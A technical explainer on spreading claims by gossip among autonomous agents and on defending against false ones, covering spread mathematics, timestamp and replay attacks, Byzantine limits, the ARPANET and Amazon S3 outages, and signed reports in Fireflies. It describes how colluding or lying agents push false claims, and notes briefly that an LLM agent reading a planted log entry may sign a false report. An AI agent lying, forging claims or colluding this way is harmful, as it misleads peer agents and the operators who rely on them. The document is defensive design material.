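# False and Malicious Claims in Gossip Among Autonomous Agents, and How to Contain Them

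## How gossip carries a claim through a population of agents

Gossip protocols, also called epidemic protocols, spread information through a large group of computers without a central server. Each computer repeatedly contacts a few others at random and passes on the information it has. Much of the mathematics comes from the study of epidemics. Distributed databases have used the method since the 1980s, and more recently researchers have proposed it for autonomous software agents, which are programs that make their own decisions and exchange messages, often using a large language model for reasoning. The basic method spreads false statements as quickly and widely as true ones, and it does not help recipients tell them apart.

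A claim is a statement, true or false, that agents pass by gossip. The agent that first makes a claim is its origin, and an agent that passes on another agent's claim is a relay. An agent accepts a claim when it treats the claim as true and acts on it. It can receive or store a claim without accepting it. In a round, every agent contacts its chosen peers once, and the fan-out is the number of peers each agent contacts.

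In this example, 1,000 agents share out work among themselves. At most 10 of them have Byzantine faults, meaning they may do anything, including lie. The claim is "agent X is down". If it is true, the other agents should stop sending work to X and take over its unfinished tasks. If they do this when the claim is false, X sits idle while they duplicate its work. Any agent can contact any other, and each contacts one peer per round (a fan-out of one).

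### One round, and three ways to exchange

Suppose agent A holds the claim when a round begins.

1. A picks one peer, B, uniformly at random.
2. A sends B the claim together with its timestamp.
3. B compares the timestamp with that of whatever it already stores about X.
4. If B has nothing on X, or something older, it stores the new claim.
5. From the next round on, B also picks a random peer and sends the claim.

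Every agent that holds the claim does the same in parallel, and none of them needs to know who else has heard it.

The classic account is *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989; first presented in 1987), which describes an effort to fix Xerox's name directory, replicated on several hundred servers. The servers mailed each update to every other site. They also compared databases in pairs at night, and whenever two disagreed, they mailed the correct value to all sites again. For a part of the directory that 300 sites held, this could send 90,000 messages in one night, enough to break mail, file transfer and name lookup. Exchanges between random pairs of servers replaced most of that traffic.

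The steps above describe a push, in which the agent with news sends it. In a pull, an agent asks a random peer whether it has anything newer. Push-pull does both in one contact. The difference between push and pull matters most near the end. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents have not heard the claim. With pull, each of the 10 asks a random peer, which has the claim about 99% of the time, so one round usually reaches them all. With push, each of the 10 has about a 37% chance of receiving no call in a given round, so the expected number left falls from 10 to 3.7, then 1.4, then 0.5.

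### Rumour-mongering and anti-entropy

If every agent repeated every claim for ever, old news would fill the network. Demers and colleagues therefore let agents lose interest. In rumour-mongering, an agent treats a new claim as "hot" and keeps passing it on until it has met too many peers that already know. In the simplest version it gives up with probability 1/k after each wasted contact. The share s of agents that never hear the claim then satisfies

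s = e^(−(k+1)(1−s)),

which gives about 20% for k = 1 and 6% for k = 2. A variant has the agent count its wasted contacts and stop after k of them. In simulations of this variant on 1,000 sites, k = 1 left 18% uninformed at a cost of 1.7 messages per site, while k = 5 left 0.12%, or about one site, at 6.7 messages. Pull did far better for similar traffic: with k = 3 and 6.1 messages per site, the share that missed out was four in a million.

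Rumour-mongering is fast and uses few resources, but it can die out before an update reaches every agent. Anti-entropy is a slower process that spreads the missed updates. At intervals, each agent picks a random partner, the two compare everything they store, and the newer version replaces the older wherever they differ. To save resources, the partners can first exchange their recent updates and a checksum, a short number computed from the whole database, and compare the full contents only if the checksums disagree. With probability 1, anti-entropy eventually brings every update, or a later one that supersedes it, to every agent. Xerox ran it in the background as a repair service.

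Current protocols mix these methods. GossipSub, for example, pushes full messages to a small set of regular peers. It sends other peers only a notice that a message exists, and they can request the message if they lack it. *DEI* (2026) used GossipSub to connect the machines in a distributed search experiment, with three regular peers for each machine.

### Seventeen rounds

How fast does "agent X is down" travel by push alone? At first the number of informed agents doubles each round, because in a population of 1,000 the few early calls rarely hit the same agent twice. Later more and more calls go to agents that already know. If a share x of the population holds the claim at the start of a round, an uninformed agent escapes all the calls with probability of about e^(−x), so the expected share at the end is

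f(x) = 1 − e^(−x)(1 − x).

Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, proved that for large populations the real process stays close to this recurrence through the main part of the spread. With one informed agent in 1,000 as the starting point, it yields these numbers:

| After round | Agents holding the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 61 |
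| 8 | 214 |
| 9 | 366 |
| 10 | 560 |
| 11 | 748 |
| 12 | 881 |
| 14 | 981 |
| 16 | 997 |
| 17 | 999 |

On a graph, this spread forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again. Round 10 alone adds 194 agents. The slow start is a problem for operators because a false claim that has reached only 6% of the population after six rounds reaches 88% after twelve.

A claim takes about 17 rounds to reach all 1,000 agents. Doubling from 1 agent to 1,000 takes log2(1000), or just under 10 rounds, and random calls take about ln(1000), or 6.9, more rounds to reach the last few agents. Demers and colleagues got almost the same figure in their simulations of 1,000 sites, where the last delivery came between 16.8 and 17.7 cycles after the start. Daknama and colleagues showed that the exact mean is about 1.18 rounds higher, or about 18 rounds, with a standard deviation of about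 1.3. At one round per second, the claim reaches the whole population in well under half a minute.

Both pieces are logarithms, so size hardly slows the process. A million agents would need about 34 rounds, twice the time for a thousand times the population. A larger fan-out shortens it further. Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, derived times for a range of such processes, each correct up to an additive constant. With three calls per agent per round, their formula comes to about 7 rounds for 1,000 agents. For one call per round it gives the following, where n is the number of agents:

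| Method | Rounds, no lost calls | For n = 1,000 | If half of all calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | log2 n + ln n | 17 | 31 |
| Pull | log2 n + log2 ln n | 13 | 27 |
| Push-pull | log3 n + log2 ln n | 9 | 16 |

These times are for agents that can answer any number of incoming calls at once. If each agent can answer only one per round, push-pull takes about 12 rounds instead of about 9.

The last column shows why engineers like gossip. A network can lose half its messages and still inform everyone in about twice the time. This robustness also helps a liar, because honest agents do nearly all the relaying whether a claim is true or false. If the 10 faulty agents drop every claim that reaches them, the effect is like losing 1% of calls, which delays a true claim by a fraction of a round. If they instead all start the same false claim together, it skips the first three doublings and reaches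 everyone about three rounds sooner than if one agent had started it.

### Truth is not a variable

The formulas take the number of agents, the fan-out and the rate of lost calls. None of them has a term for whether X is really down. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, write the S-curve as a differential equation,

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N),

where I is the number of agents aware of an update, N the size of the population and β the rate at which contacts spread it. The content of the update is missing here too. One could imagine a β that is lower for false claims, if agents checked before they relayed, but the basic protocol has no such step.

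The rule for merging conflicting versions makes the problem worse. In the Xerox design, an entry with a larger timestamp always supersedes one with a smaller timestamp. Suppose X announces at 12:00:00 that it is up, and a faulty agent issues "agent X is down" with the time 12:00:01. Every honest agent that receives both will discard the true statement and keep the false one, as the protocol requires. X can correct the entry by announcing a few seconds later that it is up. But if the faulty agent stamps its claim one hour ahead, X's corrections will be discarded for the next hour. Demers and colleagues recognized that the design depends on accurate clocks, though they treated this as a practical matter and not as an attack. If timestamps stray far from real time, they wrote, "the algorithms work formally but not practically."

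Anti-entropy repair then overwrites the entry of any agent that still stores "X is up", because that entry is now the older version. When the repair ends, all the checksums match, but every agent stores the same false claim. An agent cannot fix this by deleting its own copy, because its peers will send the claim back unless a deletion marker spreads after it.

### Why anyone wants this for software agents

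Most direct communication by agents today uses two open standards. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* explains that Agent2Agent (A2A) governs how agents communicate and coordinate across organisations, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Both send each message to a specific recipient, so the sender has to know whom to address. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, an agent publishes a file describing itself at a fixed path on its web domain, and clients can also get the file from a registry.

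Habiba and Khan (2025), in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, argue that this arrangement will strain once agents number in the thousands and come and go without notice. They want gossip as a layer beneath A2A and MCP, with the direct protocols still handling tasks that have a known sender and recipient. Gossip would do three background jobs:

- Discovery: agents keep repeating what they can do ("I can analyze images"), and newcomers become known without a directory.
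- Load sharing: agents pass round how busy they are, and work drifts towards idle peers.
- Failure detection: when an agent has been silent for a set number of rounds, its peers suspect that it has failed and spread the suspicion.

"Agent X is down" is therefore an ordinary message that agents in such a system would send many times a day. Habiba and Khan also say that gossip is unsuitable for events that need a strict order or decisions on which all agents must agree at the same instant, and they advise against using it for confidential data.

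Khan and colleagues designed an architecture around this idea. Each agent keeps a short, changing list of contacts instead of a full directory, along with a store of facts, a procedure for merging conflicting facts and a filter that selects what to repeat. The filter prioritizes urgent news and holds back routine updates. In their worked example, a factory inspection agent detects a run of defects and marks its own report as high severity, so the filter barely suppresses it. A faulty agent could get the same priority for a false claim by marking it as high severity.

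The evidence on whether gossip works better than a directory for these jobs is mixed, and most of it concerns discovery. Dazzi, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Agent Discovery for Decentralized AI Systems*, simulated 4,096 agents on 2,048 machines and compared a gossip-based network with Kademlia, a structured index that the machines maintain jointly. Kademlia found a reachable agent more reliably in most conditions, but gossip had much lower maintenance overhead and was faster in several of the unstable settings. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, got results more favorable to gossip in simulations with 100 and 200 nodes. A central registry was faster and had less overhead while the network was stable. When nodes kept dropping out, gossip within topic groups still completed every request, whereas the registry's success rate fell to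 87.5% in the harshest 200-node setting because its entries had gone stale. Both discovery tests included agents that went offline, but neither included agents that lied.

The proposals do not ignore lying. Habiba and Khan use the false rumour that an agent is down as their own example of the danger, and the two papers between them list much the same defences:

- a digital signature on each message, so that receivers can verify who issued it and detect tampering;
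- information about the source of a claim and how confident that source is;
- a reputation score for each agent, based on its past behaviour;
- a rule that an agent acts on a claim only after several independent peers have confirmed it.

Habiba and Khan add limits on how many messages an agent may send and how far each may travel, to curb flooding. They require k confirmations but do not say how large k should be, and they note that this rule works only if not too many agents collude. They also keep the "latest update wins" rule for conflicts, which lets a false report with a later timestamp displace a true one.

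Neither paper has data on whether the defences work. Khan and colleagues mention benchmark results in their introduction, but say in their experimental section that they report none. They instead describe a method for testing gossip in two settings, a factory with five agents and a disaster zone with ten. Each would be run once with direct messages only and once with gossip added, then scored on measures such as how long an alert takes to reach every agent and how quickly the group recovers from a failure. They recommend injected false information as one of the scenarios for later testing. Their architecture currently assumes honest, cooperative agents, and they write that gossip between agents still lacks a rigorous security model.

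## Deciding which claims and which failures need a defence

To write the security model that Khan and colleagues found missing, an engineer needs a list of the claims that agents will act on and a list of the failures the system has to survive. Every defence adds messages, delay or computing time, so it makes sense to use defences where a mistake does harm. Acting on a false claim that agent X is down wastes work, but ignoring a true one also does harm, because no other agent takes over X's tasks.

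### Claims the receiver can test

The right defence for a claim depends mostly on who can check it. Claims that the receiver can test itself are the easiest to handle. An agent that hears "agent X is down" can message X, and if X answers, the claim is false at that moment, however many agents have repeated it. An agent can also test a peer's claim to analyze images by sending the peer a picture whose content it already knows.

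SWIM, a 2002 protocol that keeps a current list of a group's members, detects failures with such tests. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) describe how it works. Their company, HashiCorp, builds SWIM into tools that customers run in groups of more than 6,000 members.

1. In each period, agent A picks a peer, X, and sends it a short message called a ping.
2. If X does not reply in time, A asks k other agents to ping X on its behalf.
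3. Any of them that gets a reply forwards it to A.
4. If no reply has reached A by the end of the period, A marks X as suspected and gossips the suspicion. Agents that hear it also mark X as suspected.
5. When X hears of the suspicion, it gossips that it is alive. If this message does not arrive before a timeout, the suspecting agents declare X failed and gossip that too.

The indirect pings in step 2 cover the case where X is healthy but the link between A and X is broken. They also give some protection against liars. Suppose an honest A asks three helpers, picked at random from the 1,000 agents. The chance that all three are among the 10 faulty ones, and so can hide X's reply, is less than one in a million. Faking "X is up" is easier, because A needs only one forwarded reply to clear X. The chance that at least one helper is faulty and can invent that reply is 3%.

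SWIM also resolves conflicting reports better than the Xerox timestamps do. Every status message about agent X carries a number that only X may raise. X refutes a suspicion by raising the number, and the message with the higher number takes precedence, so the result doesn't depend on the accuser's clock. But the rule works only if every agent obeys it. Without signatures, a faulty agent can send "X is down" with a higher number.

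A liar can also skip the tests and start at step 4, since the other agents believe a suspicion without checking it. They can protect themselves by pinging X before they act. If they all did so on hearing the claim, X would receive 194 extra pings in round 10 of the earlier example, and might miss some of them if it was merely busy. Agents would send fewer pings if each waited until it had work for X.

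Honest agents also make false reports. Dadgar and colleagues ran SWIM on 100 virtual machines, overloaded between 1 and 32 of them for five minutes, and counted false reports that any of the other machines had failed. Even one overloaded machine caused some false reports. With four overloaded, healthy machines made hundreds of false reports about other healthy machines. A slow machine processes replies and refutations too late, so it suspects healthy peers and gossips those suspicions to healthy machines.

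Their remedy, Lifeguard, has each agent allow for the possibility that it is the slow one. The agent keeps a counter between 0 and 8. The counter rises when a ping fails, when a helper sends no answer of any kind, or when the agent has to refute a suspicion about itself, and it falls after each successful ping. As the counter rises, the agent waits longer for replies, up to 4.5 seconds instead of half a second. It also allows more time for a refutation, though it shortens this period when other agents independently report the same suspicion. With Lifeguard, false reports began only when 16 machines were under stress at once, and healthy machines made none until the number reached 32. Dadgar and colleagues designed it for slow machines, not lying ones, and colluding agents could send matching suspicions to give X less time to object.

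High Scalability's *Using Gossip Protocols for Failure Detection, Monitoring, Messaging and Other Good Things* recommends at least two independent sources before marking a machine as down, because the observer may be the broken one. Even a reply to a ping shows only that X is running and reachable, since a faulty X can answer every ping and still do none of its work.

### Claims that need other observers

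Once X is running again, pinging it can't show whether it was down at noon. Agents that tried to reach it at noon can still report what happened, so the claim may have many witnesses. The receiver can ask several of them and wait until enough agree.

Some claims have only one observer. Only the inspection agent on a production line saw the defects it reports, and only a worker agent knows how many tasks are in its own queue. A signature shows who made the statement, and the agent's past record gives some idea of its reliability, but neither reveals a well-timed first lie from an agent with a good record. There are two practical ways to limit the damage. One is to add observers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave Byzantine faults their name, recommends this for important inputs and gives the example of using several radars in a missile defence system.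 The other is to restrict what a single report can trigger. For example, an agent could pause a production line on one inspector's report but wait for a second inspection before scrapping the batch.

A different defence works for numerical estimates, such as the average load in a group. The receiver can collect several values and take the median, which is the middle value when they are sorted. With 21 reports and at most 10 liars, the median always lies within the range of the honest values. Suppose 11 honest agents report queues of 40 to 60 tasks, averaging 50, and 10 liars report 10,000. The mean is about 4,800, but the median is at most 60. If the liars all report zero, the median is at least 40. The liars can still push the result to the edge of the honest range, so the defence works best when honest agents report similar numbers.

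### Ways a claim can go wrong

A false claim can start with its origin or pick up its error on the way, and the defences differ accordingly.

| Failure | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An overloaded agent misses X's reply and reports X down | A second test, from another place |
| Corruption in transit | A flipped bit turns "up" into "down" | A checksum on messages and on stored copies |
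| Lying origin | An agent reports X down without testing it | A test by the receiver, or other observers |
| Altering relay | A relay changes "up" to "down" before passing it on | The origin's signature |
| Withholding relay | A relay drops X's message that it is alive | Other routes for the same message |
| Equivocation | An origin tells half its peers "up" and the rest "down" | Peers compare what they received |
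| Collusion | Ten agents confirm each other's false report | More confirmations than there are colluders |
| False identities | One party runs 500 agents, which all confirm its report | Control over who can join and whose confirmation counts |

Protocols often protect against some failures and not others without making this obvious. Duan, Nicely and Zhang, in *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast in Sparse Networks*, point out that earlier protocols for loosely connected networks tolerated lying relays but assumed that the sender was honest. Those protocols guaranteed nothing if the sender gave different messages to different neighbours. An engineer who reads that a protocol is "Byzantine-tolerant" should check whether that covers a dishonest sender.

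These failures can happen without malice. Cloudflare's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* traces an outage in November 2020 to a network switch that partly failed for six minutes. Traffic would have moved to the switch's partner if it had failed completely, but because it kept working in part, it caused problems that lasted long after it recovered. Two older incidents show how far an accidental fault can spread when machines pass on what they receive.

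### The ARPANET collapse of 27 October 1980

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, consisted of computers called IMPs that passed packets to one another. On 27 October 1980 it became unusable for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) describes the investigation from inside Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network's control centre.

At least once a minute, each IMP reported which neighbors it could reach and how long packets took to get there. The reports spread by flooding: an IMP that received a newer report sent it to all its neighbors, not to a few random ones as in gossip. To recognize the newest report, IMPs used a sequence number from 0 to 63 that started again at 0 after 63. Report n counted as later than report m if

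n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32.

On the day of the failure, nearly every IMP was full of reports from IMP 50, which was off the network. The reports were identical except for their sequence numbers, which were 8, 40 and 44. By the rule, 44 is later than 40, 40 is later than 8, and 8 is later than 44. Whichever report an IMP had accepted last, another looked newer, so the three circulated indefinitely and used up the processing time and memory that other traffic needed.

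In binary, the three numbers are 001000, 101000 and 101100. Rosen concluded that there had probably been one genuine report, number 44, which lost one bit to become 40 and then another to become 8. IMP 50 and its neighbor, IMP 29, both had hardware faults at the time, and IMP 29 was dropping bits. The network used checksums only on packets. When an IMP had to resend a report, it rebuilt the packet from tables in its memory, which had no checksums. The hardware could have detected single dropped bits, but the operators had turned this check off because it gave too many false alarms and halted the machines.

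The engineers first restarted some of the IMPs in their own building. These worked until they rejoined the network and their neighbors sent them the bad reports again. The engineers took no more than an hour to find a fix, which was to make every IMP ignore reports from IMP 50. Installing it took several hours more, because they controlled the machines through the same network that had failed. Rosen noted that restarting all the IMPs simultaneously would have ended the problem immediately.

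The immediate repair replaced "≤ 32" with "< 32". The numbers 8 and 40 are exactly 32 apart, so 40 no longer counted as later than 8, which broke the circle. Rosen did not think this was enough, and wanted an alarm that would detect any process using too much of a machine's resources, whatever the cause.

### The Amazon S3 outage of 20 July 2008

Amazon S3 stores files for other companies, and in 2008 its servers used gossip to tell one another which servers were working. A server exchanged this information with another before sending it a customer's request. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), errors began to rise at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time on 20 July, and ten minutes later very few requests were succeeding. Engineers reduced the load in several stages, but this did not help. After an hour they found that many servers were spending almost all their time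 gossiping, and that an unusual number were failing while they did so.

At 10:32 a.m. the team decided to stop all communication between servers, erase the shared information about the system's state and start again. Internal communication was back by 2:20 p.m. Customers in Europe had normal service by 3:10. The United States had more servers to restart, and customers there had normal service by 4:58, more than eight hours after the outage began.

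The cause was a handful of messages in which a single bit had changed. They were still readable, so servers accepted them and passed them on, even though the information they carried about the system was wrong. Amazon used checksums to protect customers' files but not these internal messages. It later added checksums for the messages, alarms for abnormal gossip traffic, a faster way to restore the whole system, and a change that made servers gossip less about failed peers.

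In both incidents, healthy machines following the protocol spread most of the bad data. Counting faulty machines would have understated the danger, since one or two bad components were enough to stop everything. Extra copies did not help, because the machines holding them received the same bad data. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* describes the same effect on a smaller scale, where a backup computer takes over from a failed one, inherits its corrupted data and then fails as well. Checksums on stored data and messages could have stopped both outages early, but they would not have stopped a liar, who can compute a correct checksum for a false message.

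### Why three agents cannot outvote one traitor

Against deliberate lies, theory sets limits on what any protocol can do. Lamport and colleagues imagined generals who surround a city and must settle on a common plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The same problem arises with three agents. C has tested X and tells A and B the result, A and B tell each other what C said, and one of the three may be lying. A working protocol has to meet two conditions:

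- honest receivers settle on the same statement;
- if C is honest, they settle on the statement that C sent.

Suppose C is honest and tells A and B, "X is down." B is the traitor and tells A, "C told me that X is up." The second condition requires A to settle on "down".

Now suppose C is the traitor. It tells A "X is down" and B "X is up". B is honest and tells A, "C told me that X is up." A has received the same messages as before, so it must again settle on "down". B has heard "up" from C and "down" from A, so by the same reasoning it must settle on "up". Two honest agents now disagree, which breaks the first condition. Further questions do not help, because a traitor can keep giving answers that match its earlier lies.

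The same limit applies to larger groups, which need at least 3f + 1 agents to cope with f traitors. Suppose a protocol let 3f agents cope with f traitors. Three agents could then run it by each simulating f of the agents. A single traitor among the three would control only f of the simulated agents, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warned that informal arguments of this kind are often wrong and referred readers to a rigorous proof they had published earlier. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) later gave simpler proofs.

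The problem can be solved with four agents when one is a traitor. C sends its statement to A, B and D, each of them passes on what it received, and each takes the majority of the three versions it has. If D is the traitor, A and B both hold at least two copies of what C really said. If C is the traitor, A, B and D are all honest, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same result. To handle more traitors, the agents repeat the exchange in further layers.

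With the running example's 1,000 agents, the limit allows up to 333 traitors, and a group of only 31 can cope with 10. However, the original method can require about two quadrillion messages for 31 agents and 10 traitors. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong found methods that need far fewer messages, but they also proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, which is 11 for 10 traitors.

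The method also assumes that every message between honest agents arrives, that receivers know who sent it, and that they can tell when a message is missing, which requires a known bound on delays and roughly synchronized clocks. Random gossip does not provide these by itself, because an agent cannot know in which round a particular peer will call. Replacing yes-or-no statements with numbers does not remove the limit either. Lamport and colleagues showed that agreeing on a time to within ten minutes is just as hard as agreeing on it exactly, and the same applies to estimating X's load.

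### How many separate paths a claim needs

So far, every agent could speak directly to every other. When claims travel through relays, the number of routes matters too. Dolev proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982) that agreement without signatures is possible only if f is less than one third of the number of agents and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. If it is k, any two agents have at least k paths between them that share no relay.

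Dolev's *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981) shows why two agents cannot communicate reliably if half the relays between them may be faulty. Suppose all their messages pass through 20 relays, and up to 10 may be faulty. If ten relays deliver "X is down" and the other ten deliver "X is up", the receiver cannot tell which group is lying. With 21 separate paths, faulty relays can spoil at most 10, so at least 11 deliver what an honest origin sent. The receiver can accept any version that arrives by f + 1 separate paths, where f is the maximum number of faulty relays (here 10), because at least one of those paths consists entirely of honest agents.

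To use this rule, the receiver has to know the route each copy took, but a faulty relay can invent a route or leave its own name out. In Dolev's solution, each relay adds the name of the neighbor that gave it the message. The first honest agent after a liar then records the liar's name, so all the fake copies a liar produces share at least one name and do not count as separate.

Ordinary gossip keeps only the claim and its timestamp, not this record. The rule also slows gossip down. A claim normally reaches everyone in 17 rounds, but an origin that contacts one peer per round can have started at most 17 separate paths by then. With 10 faulty relays, the origin has to contact at least 21 different peers to guarantee that every agent can accept an honest claim. Networks with few fixed connections can tolerate fewer faulty relays. The machines in the *DEI* search experiment had three regular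 peers each, and three paths are enough to tolerate only one faulty relay.

Signatures relax both limits. In the three-agent case, A and B can show each other the messages that C signed. If C signed both "up" and "down", they know that C is the traitor, and both follow a rule fixed in advance. B can no longer invent a statement by C. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures make agreement possible with any number of traitors, as long as the honest agents can reach one another without relying on traitors. Signatures also lower the required connectivity from 2f + 1 to f + 1, according to *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* (Chotkan, Cox and colleagues, 2024), because a signed message needs only one honest path and f faulty relays cannot block f + 1 separate paths. Agreement still takes a minimum of f + 1 rounds, with or without signatures.

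| Faulty agents (f) | Agents needed, no signatures | Separate paths, no signatures | Separate paths, with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 31 | 21 | 11 |
| 40 | 121 | 81 | 41 |
| 333 | 1,000 | 667 | 334 |

These figures are for two-way links. Tseng and Vaidya (2012) note in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that one-way links change the connectivity condition but not the minimum number of agents.

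### Agreement on a statement does not make it true

All these theorems are about what the origin said, not whether it was true. Suppose a faulty agent signs "agent X is down" and sends the same message to everyone while X is running normally. Every honest agent accepts the statement the origin sent, as the protocol guarantees, and 990 honest agents now hold a false belief. An honest origin that wrongly took a missing reply to mean X was down would produce the same result.

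Lamport and colleagues wrote that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that the most their solution can do is to "guarantee that all processors use the same input value".

Even when agents agree on a claim about X, someone has to test X to find out whether the claim is true. The receiver can ping X, or many agents can each test it, share their results through an agreement protocol and take a majority vote. Ten liars among 1,000 agents can change the outcome of that vote only if the honest agents are almost evenly divided. The vote therefore gives strong protection when honest agents make unrelated mistakes, but weak protection when they share one, for example because a broken cable cuts most of them off from X.

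Agreement is still useful where agents have to act together. If half of them believe X is down and take over its tasks while the other half keep sending it work, the result may be worse than if they all made the same mistake. But many decisions about X don't require agreement. An agent with one task to hand out can ping X and choose another peer if it gets no answer, whatever the others believe.

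### Choosing f

The limits all depend on f, and no protocol can determine f from the messages alone. Dolev explained why a value has to be assumed. If an agent's version of a message differs from everyone else's, the sender may be faulty, but the agent and the sender may also be the only two honest members of the group. The agent can rule out the second possibility only by assuming that the group has fewer liars than that.

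f should be larger than the average number of faulty agents. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. The average is 10, but more than 10 will be faulty about 42% of the time. To keep the chance of exceeding f below one in a thousand, f has to be at least 21.

Faults often share a cause, and this matters more than the probability of independent faults. If one company operates 40 of the agents, one stolen password could compromise all 40. Agents that run on one machine or share a software update may also fail together. A reasonable way to choose f is to list these common causes, find the largest number of agents that any one of them could affect, and add some allowance for unrelated faults. Without signatures, unreliable links count as faults too, because the receiver cannot tell a broken link from a faulty agent. Chotkan and colleagues show that if the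 operator can vouch for certain agents, such as its own gateways, receivers can leave them out when checking whether paths are separate, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

Setting f very high can stop agents from accepting true claims. A system that allows for 333 faulty agents must require at least 334 confirmations to guarantee that at least one comes from an honest agent. If X is down but only 20 agents have tried to contact it, the others will never accept that it is down.

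If more than f agents are faulty, the guarantee no longer holds, though the system may still work. Suppose f is 10 and 11 agents are faulty. If they have only crashed, they spread no false claims, but if they collude, they can supply 11 matching reports, and every honest agent that relies on the count will accept them. Honest agents cannot tell from those reports that more than 10 agents are faulty. But if an agent receives both "up" and "down" from the same origin, each by f + 1 separate paths, then either the origin has sent conflicting claims or more than f agents are faulty. An operator who sees this repeatedly, with origins that show no other sign of trouble, has reason to think that f is too low.

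## Signing claims and catching a source that signs two versions

A digital signature lets a receiver check which agent made a claim, even after hundreds of others have relayed it. Standard software libraries handle the cryptography, so the operator's work is mostly managing the keys and deciding exactly what each signature covers.

### From a key to a signed claim

1. Each agent generates a private key, which it keeps secret and signs with, and a matching public key, which other agents use to check its signatures.
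2. A certificate authority (CA), which all the agents trust, checks who runs the agent and signs a certificate that ties the public key to it.
3. When the agent makes a claim, it adds a sequence number and signs the two together.
4. Every agent that receives the claim checks the certificate and the signature before relaying anything.
5. If a key leaks or its owner misbehaves, the CA revokes the certificate, and agents stop accepting that key.

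The gossip system Fireflies works in a similar way. Like SWIM, it gives each member of a group a current list of the others, but it also works when some members lie. Johansen, Allavena and van Renesse (2006) presented it in *Fireflies*, and Johansen, Van Renesse and colleagues (2015) extended it in a longer paper, also called *Fireflies*. The system relies on the certificate authority (CA) to issue certificates carefully, because one party that obtained 500 certificates could pose as 500 agents.

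The sequence number helps prevent replay attacks, in which an agent resends an old message whose signature is still valid. Suppose X was down on Monday and agent B signed a true report of it. On Thursday, when X is running again, a faulty agent can resend that report. If receivers remember the highest number they have seen from each key and ignore anything lower, most replays fail, but an agent that joined on Wednesday has no record of B's later messages and may believe the old report.

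Fireflies closes this gap by tying each report about an agent X to X's state. X signs a short "note" that it is alive, containing a number that only X can raise. A report that X is down has to quote X's latest note. Once X publishes a newer note, the old report is void for every agent that has the new note, no matter who replays it. A faulty agent also can't attach a later time or a higher number to a false claim about X, as it could with the Xerox timestamps and SWIM, because it would need X's private key.

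Checking before relaying stops a forged claim at the first honest agent it reaches. If agents relayed first and checked later, a forgery would use as much traffic as a genuine claim, even if no honest agent believed it. Fireflies members also discard any message they cannot yet check, for example because the signer's certificate has not arrived, since an attacker could fill their memory with such messages if they stored them. To keep this rule from blocking honest messages, members exchange certificates first when they compare data, then notes, and then reports of failures. The certificates and notes of 1,000 agents take up less than half a megabyte.

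Revocation is slower. If the list of revoked certificates spreads by gossip, it takes about 17 rounds to reach all 1,000 agents, and a thief can use a stolen key on any agent that has not yet received the list. The thief can also backdate claims, so nobody can tell from the messages alone which ones the rightful owner signed. It is safest for agents to stop relying on every claim supported only by the revoked key, and to test X again if they still need to know whether it is down.

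### What a valid signature proves

If the signature check succeeds, the receiver knows that someone with a particular private key signed the message and that no relay has altered it since. The certificate identifies the agent that the key belongs to. The receiver does not learn whether the claim is true, whether the agent was mistaken or deceived, or whether an intruder was using its key.

Suppose L, one of the 10 faulty agents, signs "agent X is down" with its own key while X is running normally. L's certificate is valid, the sequence number is new and the signature matches, so every honest agent that checks the message relays it. The claim spreads as it would have without signatures, and any agent that accepts all claims with valid signatures stops sending work to X.

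An honest agent can also sign a false claim. If an agent built on a language model reads a planted log entry saying that X has shut down, it may believe the entry and put a genuine signature on a false report.

Signatures still help in two ways. L has to put its own name to the lie, so other agents can count it against L's record. And L can speak only for itself. Without signatures, one liar could forward made-up confirmations from 500 honest agents. With them, 10 faulty agents can produce 10 signatures between them, as long as they don't steal other agents' keys. This makes it possible to count confirmations at all. (Some schemes get a similar effect with secret keys that groups of agents share, which are cheaper to check.)

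### How Fireflies limits who can report whom

Fireflies deals with L's signed lie by allowing only a few agents to report X. It places all the members on a circle, or ring. A member's position comes from a hash function, which turns its input into a number that looks random but comes out the same for everyone who computes it:

position of member m on ring r = H(identity of m, r).

Members are arranged on several rings, each in a different order. Each member monitors the next one on every ring, so each member has several monitors. In an example with seven members, A to G, and three rings, A, F and D monitor B, while B monitors C, G and E. Anyone can compute the positions and check whether an accuser is a monitor of the member it accuses. The CA assigns identities at random, so a corrupt member can't choose whom it monitors.

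Suppose M is one of X's monitors.

1. M pings X at regular intervals. Each ping contains a new random number, which X signs and sends back. No other agent can therefore answer for X or reuse one of its old answers.
2. If several pings in a row fail, M signs an accusation that quotes X's latest note, and gossips it.
3. Each receiver checks the signatures, checks that the note is the latest it has from X, and checks that M is entitled to accuse X. It then starts a timer of length 2Δ, where Δ is the time within which gossip almost certainly reaches every honest member.
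4. If X is running, it hears of the accusation within Δ and gossips a new note with a higher number. This rebuttal reaches the others within another Δ and cancels the accusation.
5. If the timer runs out first, the receiver removes X from its list.

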